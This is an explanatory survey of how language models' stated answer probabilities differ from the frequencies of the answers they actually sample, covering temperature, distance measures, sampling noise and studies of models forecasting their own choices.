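# The gap between the answer probabilities language models state and how often they give each answer

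## What are the two distributions being compared?

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Each piece is chosen partly by chance, so the model may answer the same question differently in two fresh conversations. A researcher can ask the question many times in separate calls (requests that each start from the prompt and nothing else) and count the answers. The share of each answer is the sampled distribution. The researcher can also ask the model to state the probabilities. The percentages it writes make up the stated distribution, which often differs from the sampled one.

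Suppose a researcher asks a model in 50 separate calls which of three cities, Vienna, Prague or Lisbon, receives the most visitors in a year. The model answers Vienna 41 times, Prague 7 times and Lisbon twice, so the sampled distribution is 82%, 14% and 4%. In one further call, the researcher asks for percentages, and the model writes 55% for Vienna, 30% for Prague and 15% for Lisbon. Whether the difference between the two distributions is an error depends on how the researcher worded the request for percentages.

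The comparison matters, for example, when a person asks a model for advice. They see one answer, perhaps with a percentage attached, but not the answers the model would give if asked the same question 49 more times. If those answers would vary, the percentage is the only warning the person gets.

Social scientists use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They treat each call as one person's reply, so the result is the spread of replies across calls. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on surveys and economic games, and found that general-purpose models tend to understate how much people differ.

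Some agents have to act at random. Suppose an operator tells an agent to inspect one shipment in ten, unpredictably, and each decision is a fresh call. The agent cannot see its earlier decisions, so the probability of inspection must be one in ten on every call.

### From next-token probabilities to a distribution over answers

At each step the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, with a setting $T$, the temperature, that the operator of the model chooses:

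$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

Ordinary software then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that the drawing procedure supplies the randomness, while the model supplies the probabilities. The network itself therefore does not need to behave randomly.

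At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities unchanged. Other settings raise each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model must answer with only a city's name and gives Vienna 0.80, Prague 0.15 and Lisbon 0.05. These become roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 at temperature 2, and 0.96, 0.03 and less than 0.01 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so all 50 calls should return Vienna, apart from small irregularities in how a provider runs the model. Temperature also has a practical upper limit. In an experiment in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o produced erratic and nonsensical text once the temperature passed 1.8.

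Some recent commercial models don't let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's error log shows a GPT-5 model rejecting every value except the default of 1. Fifty calls to such a model give its sampled distribution at the maker's setting, but a researcher cannot check how much that distribution would change at another temperature.

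So far the answer has been a single token. Usually it is a sentence, and many sentences express the same answer: "Vienna", "It's Vienna", "Of the three, Vienna draws the most visitors". The probability of an answer $x$ is the sum over all of them,

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the model writes the complete text $y$, and $\varphi$ is a rule that assigns each text to the answer it expresses. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define the model's distribution over outcomes this way, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the same sum for open-ended questions. No one can list every possible sentence, so in practice researchers estimate the sum by drawing texts and sorting them.

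Sorting the replies takes some judgement. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second, strong language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. Arabi and colleagues use a stricter parser and treat any reply that states no valid outcome as an extra outcome, so rambling replies count against the model in the comparison. Some replies have no clear category. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask what a program should do with "probably heads". In the city case, a reply that names Vienna but adds that Prague may have overtaken it raises the same difficulty. A parser that files it under Vienna makes the sampled distribution look more concentrated than the replies were.

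Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the token probabilities in a single call can differ from the model's overall answer probabilities. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) treats each call as two draws, first of a line of reasoning and then of an answer from the probabilities that reasoning has led to. Suppose 85% of calls begin with hotel statistics and arrive at a probability of 0.95 for Vienna, while the other 15% begin with the crowds on Charles Bridge and arrive at 0.10. Overall, Vienna has a probability of 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.82, but the token probabilities just before the answer would show 0.95 in most calls and 0.10 in the rest. Sun and Zhang prove that the average of these readings over many runs converges to the same shares as counting the answers, provided that the software samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary.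 The average converges in fewer runs than counting does, but many providers do not expose the readings.

A sampled distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the temperature and even the answer format. Sun and Zhang had GPT-4o play a shopper choosing between two brands of diapers and varied the price of one. The model's choices were more sensitive to price when it had to answer in one word than when it could phrase its choice freely.

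### Why the percentages are a separate piece of text

The model also samples its stated distribution token by token, in response to a prompt that asks for percentages. It might write 55%, 30% and 15% on one call and 60%, 25% and 15% on another. A stated distribution is therefore one draw from a distribution over possible statements, and careful studies average several draws.

The way developers train language models helps explain why the percentages need not match the counts. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the model to assign high probability to the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Researchers usually get answers from it by writing a question followed by a blank for the answer. Developers then train the base model further on examples of good responses to instructions,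 and commonly also with rewards, which raise the probability of high-scoring responses. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in a chat window. Wagner and Abend point out that developers reward individual outputs, never a distribution. Maximizing the reward alone would put all the model's probability on the best-scoring response, so developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

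Ordinary training doesn't compare the answers a model gives under one prompt with the percentages it states under another. People who write percentages on the internet are nearly always describing the world, not how often they will give a particular reply. To enforce a match, a trainer would have to draw many answers to the city question, tally them, and score the stated percentages against the tally.

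The two could still match. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a base model some information about its own answers before it starts writing them. If a model put 70% of its probability on one answer to each question and that answer were right only 60% of the time, a simple downward correction would lower its training loss, and a well-trained model should already have made it. To make that correction, the model must internally represent how likely it is to give a Vienna-type answer before it writes the first word. That information might also influence a written percentage, but their argument concerns the answers and gives no reason to expect the information to affect the digits.

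Sun and Zhang's shopper shows how much the two distributions can differ. They first asked for a choice, then asked for the probability of each purchase, keeping the shop, the brands and the 16 prices the same. In the choices, the share of the brand whose price varied fell as its price rose. The stated probability of buying it stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 throughout, which on its own would suggest that the shopper barely notices prices.

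### Four questions that all produce percentages

In the shopper example, "you" could have meant either the model or the customer it was playing, and similar ambiguity occurs throughout the subject. At least four different requests could have led to the 55%, 30% and 15% in the city example.

The researcher may have asked how often the model would give each city if it met the question again in fresh calls. Of the four replies, only this self-prediction is about the model's ordinary answers, so a perfect one would match the sampled distribution. The two can differ for three reasons that don't count as error, but any difference beyond those does. The prompt seldom reveals the temperature, and the right forecast is 100% for one city at temperature 0 and a much flatter distribution at temperature 2. The model may also predict what it would answer quickly, while the actual calls include a page of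 reasoning. Finally, with only 50 calls, the counts will vary by chance.

The researcher may instead have asked how likely each city is to be the correct answer. The percentage attached to an answer is then verbalized confidence, and it can rightly differ widely from the sampled share. Suppose the 55%, 30% and 15% are accurate, meaning that on questions like this one the favourite is right 55% of the time and the others 30% and 15%. A model that always names the favourite will be right 55% of the time. If it drew its answers in proportion to its confidence, it would be right only 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15², or about 42%, of the time. It is therefore good practice for the model to give the same answer in all 50 calls while stating 55% confidence. Wagner and Abend argue on this basis that much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error, because a model that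 aims at accuracy ought to concentrate on its best guess, however doubtful that guess is.

Repeated answers can still be evidence of doubt, even though that argument is right about what an accuracy-seeking model should do. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models giving short answers come close to the ideal in which, when 70% of the samples agree on an answer, that answer is correct about 70% of the time. Even for an instruction-tuned model, sample agreement (the share of repeated answers that match the most common one) gives some information about correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared it with verbalized confidence, averaged over ten self-ratings, on 50 questions from the science test GPQA, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for verbalized confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance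 with only 50 questions. Both correlations are low, and neither measure could replace the other.

Third, a user could ask what share of people would name each city. The stated distribution then describes a population, and the model's own answers need not resemble it. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model can report that figure accurately and still answer "round" in every call, and telling one user in ten that the Earth is flat would make it a worse model. The sampled distribution should follow the population only when the prompt has the model answer as a member of that population, as in simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues compare two methods on American opinion polls. One uses a single call to ask for the public's distribution of answers, and the other uses 100 calls in which the model plays 100 different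 respondents. In the second method, the pooled replies should match the public's answers. Repeated calls for one simulated respondent could reasonably vary less, since a single person with a known age, income and party is more predictable than a country.

Finally, the prompt may have set the percentages itself, for example by asking the model to name one of the three cities at random, with a probability of 50% for Lisbon, 30% for Prague and 20% for Vienna. This is a target distribution. The user could have chosen any numbers, so the target need not resemble the 41, 7 and 2 of the original question. It should match a new count taken under the new prompt, where 50 calls should give around 25, 15 and 10. A model can repeat the target just by reading the prompt, so a gap between target and draws is a failure to carry out an instruction, regardless of what the model can tell about itself. Instruction-tuned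 models often fail in this way, many of them by settling on one answer. Others miss the target in odder ways. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, it gave heads a probability of 0.678.

Wagner and Abend's defence of concentrated answers doesn't apply when a prompt asks for a random draw, because there is no best guess to concentrate on. For such cases, they suggest having the model write out the probabilities. Ordinary software could then make the draw, provided the task allows a program to run between the model's output and the action.

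## How is the gap measured, and how much of it is noise?

Suppose a researcher wants a model to suggest dinner from a list of three dishes. The researcher first asks how often the model would name each dish over many fresh calls. The model states 0.6 for pasta, 0.3 for risotto and 0.1 for curry. In 50 calls it then suggests pasta 46 times, risotto 4 times and curry never, so the sampled distribution is 0.92, 0.08 and 0. The two distributions should match, because the researcher asked the model to predict its own answers. The size of the gap between them depends partly on the measure.

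### Size and direction

The most common measure is total variation distance. With $p(x)$ for the stated probability of answer $x$ and $q(x)$ for its sampled share, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

For the dinners, the distance is (0.32 + 0.22 + 0.10)/2, or 0.32. The forecast implied 30, 15 and 5 suggestions out of 50, but pasta got 16 more than its share, which is 32% of the total. Arabi and colleagues note that the distance also equals the largest error in the probability of any set of answers, such as "anything except pasta".

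Total variation has no direction. If the model had suggested the three dishes with shares of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42, the distance would again be 0.32, but the samples would be flatter than the forecast instead of sharper. Entropy separates the two cases:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely (1.58 bits for three answers). The stated distribution has about 1.30 bits and the sampled one 0.40, so the sampled answers are much more concentrated. But entropy ignores which answer has which probability. If a model states 80% for tea and 20% for coffee, then picks coffee 80% of the time, the entropy difference is zero but the total variation distance is 0.6.

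The sharpening exponent $b$ also gives direction. It is the power that best turns the stated probabilities into the sampled ones:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)^b}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^b}$$

An exponent of 1 means no change, above 1 means sharper samples and below 1 means flatter ones. The best fit for the dinners is about 3.6, which predicts shares of 92%, 8% and 0.2%. These are very close to the counts, so the model's samples here are well described as a sharpened version of what it states. Applying an exponent of 3.6 is equivalent to sampling from the stated distribution at a temperature of 0.28. A single exponent can't describe every gap, though. A positive exponent keeps the order of the answers and a negative one reverses it, so the fit is poor when the model favours a different dish from the one it predicted without reversing the whole order. If the stated distribution is even, every exponent leaves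 it even, so the fit is uninformative.

Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory and depends on which distribution goes first:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

With the sampled distribution first, the divergence is 0.41 bits. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, this is how much worse the forecast scored on the actual answers than a forecast matching the sampled frequencies would have. With the stated distribution first, the divergence is infinite, because the model stated 10% for curry but curry never appeared in the samples. The usual fix is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. Adding 1 gives 0.40 bits, adding 0.5 gives 0.52 and adding 0.01 gives 1.10, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Jang and colleagues use total variation partly because it avoids infinite values. Like total variation, the divergence doesn't show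 whether the samples are flatter or sharper than the stated distribution.

When the answers are numbers, total variation treats 49 in place of 50 as no less wrong than 1 in place of 50. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the number line the probability has to move. Researchers have built other scores for uncertainty that a model expresses in words, including the SelfReflect metric and the faithfulness score.

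### What chance alone produces

Take a question with two answers that the model really does give half the time each, and suppose it states exactly 50% and 50%. An exact 25–25 split turns up in only about 11% of samples of 50 calls. On average the counts miss the perfect forecast by a total variation distance of 0.056. For $n$ calls the expected miss is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \sum_x \sqrt{\frac{p(x)\,(1-p(x))}{2\pi n}}$$

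so four times as many calls halve it, and more possible answers raise it. The table gives the average miss of a perfect forecast in three cases.

| Separate calls | Two answers, 50/50 | Three answers, 60/30/10 | Thirty equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.068 |

With thirty equally likely answers and 50 calls, a perfect forecast would show about as large a distance as the dinner forecast. A raw distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of calls and possible answers.

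Arabi and colleagues correct for this with what they call excess total variation, which is the measured distance minus the average distance of a perfect sampler at the same number of draws. For the dinners that would be 0.32 − 0.07, or 0.25. The correction is right for a model that is nearly perfect, but too large for one that is far off. Pasta's share would exceed 0.6 in almost any sample of 50 from this model, so chance raises the distance about as often as it lowers it, and there is no upward bias to subtract. The distance is still uncertain, because a 95% interval for pasta's share runs from about 0.81 to 0.97, which puts the true distance between about 0.21 and 0.37. Curry never came up in the 50 draws, but its true share could still be up to about 6%.

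Entropy is biased in the opposite direction, because small samples miss rare answers and make the model's distribution look more concentrated than it is. With 30 equally likely answers and 50 calls, the entropy of the counts is on average about half a bit below the true value. Anyone who claims that models' answers are more concentrated than their stated probabilities has to rule out this bias first.

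Zhao and colleagues describe the error from separate calls as the sum of a fixed mismatch and noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of calls. Only the fixed mismatch is a property of the model. They used 1,000 calls for each of 15 target distributions and 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they criticise earlier work for stopping at 100 samples. They also ran significance tests to check whether chance could explain a gap. With enough calls, a model fails such a test even when its gap is trivial, so the pass rate doesn't measure how large the gap is.

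### Noise ceilings for correlations

Some studies test whether a model can predict how its rates of a behavior differ across many situations, for instance in which school subjects it most often gives in when a user objects. They correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones. Noise in the measured rates limits this correlation even for a perfect predictor, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

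Suppose the true rates in different subjects centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the researcher measures each rate with 20 calls. Chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so only 44% of the variance in the measured rates is real. This share is called the reliability, and it is also the expected correlation between two repetitions of the whole measurement. A perfect prediction of the true rates has no noise of its own, so its expected correlation with the measured rates is higher, at 0.67, the square root of the reliability. An observed correlation of 0.40 would thus be 60% of the maximum expected. With 100 calls per subject, that maximum would be 0.89.

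*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) computed such ceilings for nine behavioural tests and twelve model settings. Blandfort and Pawar used each measured rate and its number of trials to simulate pairs of repeated measurements 300 times. The average correlation within pairs gave the reliability, and its square root gave the ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. Without that step, a low correlation could mean either that the model can't predict its behaviour or that there was nothing stable to predict.

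Correlation is also an incomplete measure of accuracy, since a model that understates every rate by 30 points still gets a perfect correlation. In one test, GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in none of the 24 conditions, so predicting 0% throughout would have been exactly right, yet the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average absolute error and the average signed error, which is negative when a model understates.

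### Choices that change the sampled distribution

The researcher's temperature setting directly changes the exponent. If each dish is a single token, an exponent of 3.6 at temperature 1 becomes 7.2 at temperature 0.5 and 1.8 at temperature 2. Measured sharpness therefore depends partly on the setting. Blandfort and Pawar collected predictions at temperature 0 and measured behaviour at other settings. They argue that the mismatch can shift the level of the predictions but has little effect on correlations, an argument that wouldn't hold for total variation.

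Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling one. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of open models for random whole numbers and calculated the effect of keeping only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. At temperature 1, this added a median of 0.035 to the distance from an even distribution. The increase is modest, but it is more than half the average error that chance alone produces when a model choosing between two equally likely answers is called 50 times.

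Reasoning before answering can produce a different distribution. Ansari turned reasoning off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which reason before answering by default, and warns that the results may not hold with it on. Blandfort and Pawar treat the same model with and without reasoning as two separate models.

The order of the options matters too. A model that always picks the first of three dishes gives the same answer in every call if the order is fixed, but gives each dish a third of the time if the order is shuffled. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play survey respondents, they varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description from call to call. The distance between the model's answers and the public's real answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had no such effect. Shuffling is useful for simulating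 a population, but a shuffled sample pools the distributions of many prompts, so it may not match a forecast made for one fixed prompt.

Asking for all the answers in one reply changes even more, because each answer can depend on the earlier ones, which lets the model balance them. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, the median model passed 7% of the distributions when it produced 1,000 draws in a single reply, while 10 of the 11 models passed none when the 1,000 draws came from separate calls.

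The researcher then has to sort the replies into categories. Merging categories can never increase total variation and often reduces it. If pasta and risotto both count as "Italian", the dinner forecast becomes 0.9 and 0.1 against 1 and 0, and the distance falls from 0.32 to 0.10. The treatment of invalid replies can matter even more. If a model refuses half the time and otherwise matches its forecast exactly, the distance is 0 when the researcher drops the refusals and 0.5 when they count as a separate answer. Arabi and colleagues count them as an extra outcome during training, but leave them out of the reported errors and give their frequency separately. Ansari excludes any case where a valid number has less than a 10% chance of appearing, because the remaining distribution would describe only a small part of the model's behavior.

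### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

With open models, a researcher can compute the answer probabilities from the token probabilities instead of sampling answers. For each number, Ansari multiplies the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include that of "17", which can start with the same token. Ansari then adds the probabilities of the versions with and without a leading space. The result has no sampling error, but it omits unusual spellings.

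As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, at temperature 0.7. Only about 720 of them (14%) were valid numbers and could be used. The distance from an even distribution was 0.7075 by calculation and 0.7280 by counting. Ansari attributes the difference to the upward bias of distances estimated from samples.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, took the same approach to coin flips. They averaged over 50 wordings of the prompt and accounted for models that split "tails" into two tokens. They also rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1, which hides how often the model would have replied with something else. Arabi and colleagues used exact probabilities to show that a gap was not just sampling noise. On target distributions with at most 12 outcomes, the median distance between Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's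 exact probabilities and the target was 0.37.

When a model writes some text before its choice, averaging the readings over runs can still greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In Sun and Zhang's shopping experiment, GPT-4o's readings varied much less than its choices, so counting choices needed about 24 times as many runs for the same accuracy. With the newer GPT-5.2, counting needed about six times as many. The saving depends on how uncertain the answer still is when the model reaches the deciding token. In the earlier Vienna example, the reasoning mostly settled the answer, and readings of 0.95 or 0.10 would cut the number of runs by a factor of only about 1.6. Reading probabilities therefore has less of an advantage over counting for models that reason at length.

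Exact probabilities also depend on the machine that computes them. Ansari ran the same models on two computers with different number formats, and the median distance between the two computers' distributions was 0.017. At temperature 0, the computers gave different answers in 8 of 125 cases, because a rounding difference can decide a near-tie.

### Stated numbers depend on the request

Stated probabilities are less stable than their precision suggests. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. They asked about correctness, so the results concern verbalized confidence. The models expressed it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and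 passing, where a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass earned 0.

If all three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. Before running the test, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and passing decisions.

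Part of the reason is that the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 numeric reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models also passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. Perhaps the models misjudged the scoring, or perhaps the number never reflected the confidence behind the decision. The models are small and date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even so, a gap measured with only one request format could be largely an effect of that format.

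Even with the wording fixed, a researcher can score one report or the average of several, and the results can differ sharply. Suppose a model states 90% tea and 10% coffee in half its reports and the reverse in the other half, while its actual answers split evenly. Each report is off by 0.4, which is the relevant error for a user who sees only one, but the average of the reports matches the actual split. Averaging also makes the stated distribution look flatter than it was in any of the reports.

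Measuring a stated distribution can add sampling noise to it. In one test, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target distribution and had it write out the probabilities once. They then used ordinary software to draw 200 answers from those probabilities and measured how far the answers were from the target. For an even five-way target, they report a distance of 0.045. A perfect sampler would average about 0.056 at 200 draws, so the written probabilities may have contained no error.

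## How well do models forecast their own answers?

Models have forecast their own answers poorly in most studies that tested this. They most often err by spreading probability over answers they rarely or never give, but sometimes they confidently predict the wrong answer instead. How much of this error is a failure of self-prediction depends on what the researchers asked the models for and what they compared the responses with.

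### Stated and actual choices as a price changes

Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment has the cleanest design, because the prompts for GPT-4o's choices and for its stated probabilities differ only in what they request. Sun and Zhang had the model choose between Huggies, fixed at 30 cents a diaper, and Pampers, priced at every whole cent from 25 to 40. They repeated the question 1,000 times at each Pampers price, at temperature 1.

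GPT-4o's choices depended strongly on price. It almost always chose Pampers below 30 cents, did so about half the time at 34 cents, and averaged 68% across all prices. Sun and Zhang fitted a logit model, a standard model of consumer choice, in which each extra cent lowers the odds of choosing Pampers by about 37%. The stated probability only ranged from 0.42 to 0.49, although the prices in the experiment spanned 15 cents. In the fitted model, a price change of about 0.6 cents is enough to move the probability of choosing Pampers between those two values.

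At low prices, the stated distribution is therefore much flatter than the sampled one. The total variation distance there is about 0.5 or more, because the model states a less than 50% chance of picking a brand that it picks nearly every time. Near 34 cents, the stated and sampled figures for Pampers almost agree, but only because the sampled share passes the stated one as it falls. No single sharpening exponent can describe this gap, since the model states almost the same distribution at 29 cents, where it picks Pampers nearly every time, as at 34 cents, where it picks Pampers about half the time.

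Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to articulate their choice probabilities, much as people can't say exactly how strong their preferences are, but they don't settle on a cause. The prompt's wording may have contributed to the gap. The request for percentages included the instruction "Do not just pick one brand; give a probability for every option," which a model could reasonably read as a request to spread probability across the options. One option was "neither", which GPT-4o never chose in 16,000 runs. The prompt also cast the model as a shopper, so the percentages may describe shoppers in general.

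Neither explanation accounts for the missing price effect. Shoppers in general also buy less of a brand when it becomes 60% more expensive, and a model that gives every option some probability can still state 90% at one price and 20% at another. Reasoning before the choice doesn't explain the difference either, because GPT-4o named its choice after about six tokens on average, usually in a sentence that began "I would choose". Sun and Zhang repeated the choices with the newer GPT-5.2, but they compared choices with stated probabilities only for GPT-4o.

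Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used a request that refers more clearly to the model's own behaviour. In one task from their benchmark, which builds on work by Binder and colleagues, the model had to state the probability that some feature would appear if it answered "multiple times with resampling". In one example, the prompt was to write a Python function that measures how deeply parentheses are nested, and the feature was a call to any of a list of built-in functions, such as `max()`. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stated 0.92, but only one of its five sampled programs contained such a call.

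Five samples are enough to show the error here. If the true rate were 0.92, a count of one or zero would come up about twice in 10,000 attempts. The model's written reasoning contains a clue to why the forecast was wrong. The model mentioned the plain comparison that the other four programs used, but dismissed it as less common because `max()` is idiomatic. That may be a fair description of how programmers write this function, but it was a bad forecast of how Opus 4.7 would write it. The stated distribution was about as concentrated as the sampled one, but it put most of the probability on the wrong option.

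Zeng and colleagues picked this case to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. For that they use a score. A forecast $\hat{r}$ of a measured rate $r$ earns

$$1-(\hat{r}-r)^2$$

which is 0.48 for Opus 4.7 in the example. They then subtract the score of a dummy predictor that gives the model's average rate every time. The difference is the model's skill, and it is zero for a model that knows its average behaviour but can't tell one prompt from another. For forecasts of rates, skill can't exceed the variance of the measured rates, which is at most 0.25, so a small number can still represent a good forecast. Across the benchmark's nine tasks and 18 models, Zeng and colleagues found some skill, but much less than the maximum. The ranking of models on individual tasks didn't simply follow their general ability.

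### Describing every possible answer in one reply

*SelfReflect*, a study from Apple (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond forecasts for two brands or one feature. It tests whether a model can write a short summary of all the answers it might give, with some indication of how likely each one is. For example, the summary could say that the answer is most likely Paris, but could also be Marseille or Toulouse.

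The researchers built a metric from a fill-in-the-blank test because they couldn't compute total variation directly from prose. They draw 50 answers from the model and separately obtain its summary. They then draw a fresh answer and blank out one word. A second model, the judge, predicts the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the judge should make the same prediction both times.

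The distance between the judge's two sets of word probabilities is the penalty for that blank. Kirchhof and colleagues call it a Wasserstein distance, but for words, which have no natural order, they calculate it in the same way as total variation. Before comparing the predictions they flatten them, so that synonyms count for something. They repeat the test for every word in 50 fresh answers, apart from common words such as "the", and average over 1,000 questions from each dataset. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the two predictions agree for every blank exactly when

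$$I(S;B) = I(A_{1:N};B)$$

Here $S$ is the summary, $A_{1:N}$ are the sampled answers, $B$ is a fresh answer, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

A small example of how the metric scores summaries uses seven sampled answers to the question of who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four answers name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel. Scores are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. A summary that names only Röntgen scores 102. Adding the other candidates as less likely possibilities lowers the score to 84, and adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays lowers it to 78. A summary that lists all the candidates but wrongly calls Becquerel the most likely scores 92.

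Even a good summary therefore scores far from zero, and both missing details and wrong probabilities worsen the score. In this example, leaving out the alternatives worsened it by 18 points and naming the wrong favourite by 8. The metric is better suited to comparing methods over thousands of questions than to measuring how wrong one set of percentages is, but it tracks human judgement well. When people compared pairs of summaries, the metric's agreement with the majority was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 between individual people.

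Kirchhof and colleagues compared each summary with the model's greedy answer, produced by always taking the most likely next token, on 3,000 factual questions. The greedy answer doesn't necessarily mention alternatives, so a faithful summary should score higher than it whenever the samples vary. The table shows scores for five of the 16 instruction-tuned models they tested.

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary in one pass | Summary after reasoning | Summary after seeing 20 sampled answers |
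|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Summaries written without seeing any samples did not reliably beat the greedy answer. Three small models improved by a point or two, but most of the larger ones did worse. The four Gemma 3 models fell behind by 11 to 20 points. Scores also worsened for models trained to reason at length, from 96 to 105 for QwQ 32B and from 93 to 96 for Qwen3 32B. A lack of room for alternatives doesn't by itself explain the poor scores, because the reasoned summaries were the longest.

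When the researchers drew 20 answers first and put them in the prompt, summaries from 15 of the 16 models beat the greedy answer by 4 to 8 points. These models can evidently describe a spread of answers when they are shown it, but they lack accurate information about the spread without the samples. Training Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of real samples, to teach it to describe the spread without seeing samples, improved its scores on the training questions but not on new ones.

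The greedy answer is a strong competitor partly because many of these models barely vary. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half the questions, and a single answer is then the best possible summary. For this model, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash check whether the samples and the reasoned summary each contained one answer or several:

| | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
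|---|---|---|
| Samples hold one answer | 18% | 36% |
| Samples hold several | 7% | 39% |

When the samples agreed, the summary still listed alternatives that they did not contain in two thirds of cases, or 36% of all questions. When the samples varied, the summary listed alternatives 85% of the time. Kirchhof and colleagues call listing alternatives and variation in the samples nearly independent. The relationship is weak, so a user could learn very little from the summary about whether the model's answers would vary.

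As in the diaper experiment at low prices, the model's statements showed more spread than its answers. The prompts asked for all possible answers, which again leaves room for another reading. A model could take "possible" to mean "possibly correct", and then it would be right to name three candidates even if it always gives the same one. The reasoned summaries were slightly more likely than a single answer to include the truth on one of the datasets, where a judge model found the correct answer in 74.1% of the summaries from Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 71.3% of its greedy answers. But a reader who took the summaries as forecasts of the next 50 replies would expect far more variety than the model produces.

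### Forecasting a verdict before the reasoning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Me, Myself, and π*, using the Introspect-Bench benchmark. Their main test of longer-range forecasts uses ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, A and B. They generated 750 dilemmas by combining moral conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, with different relationships, settings and complications. They kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most, so that a forecaster couldn't succeed by naming an obvious answer.

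For each dilemma, the model reasons step by step and then states how likely it is to take each action. The average of these probabilities over ten runs is its reasoned verdict. In a separate prompt, the model must give its probabilities immediately, which the authors call its gut response. In a third prompt, the model is told that it is about to reason through the dilemma and must predict, without reasoning, the probabilities it will state afterwards. If this forecast is closer to the reasoned verdict than the gut response is, the model has anticipated some of the effect of its reasoning.

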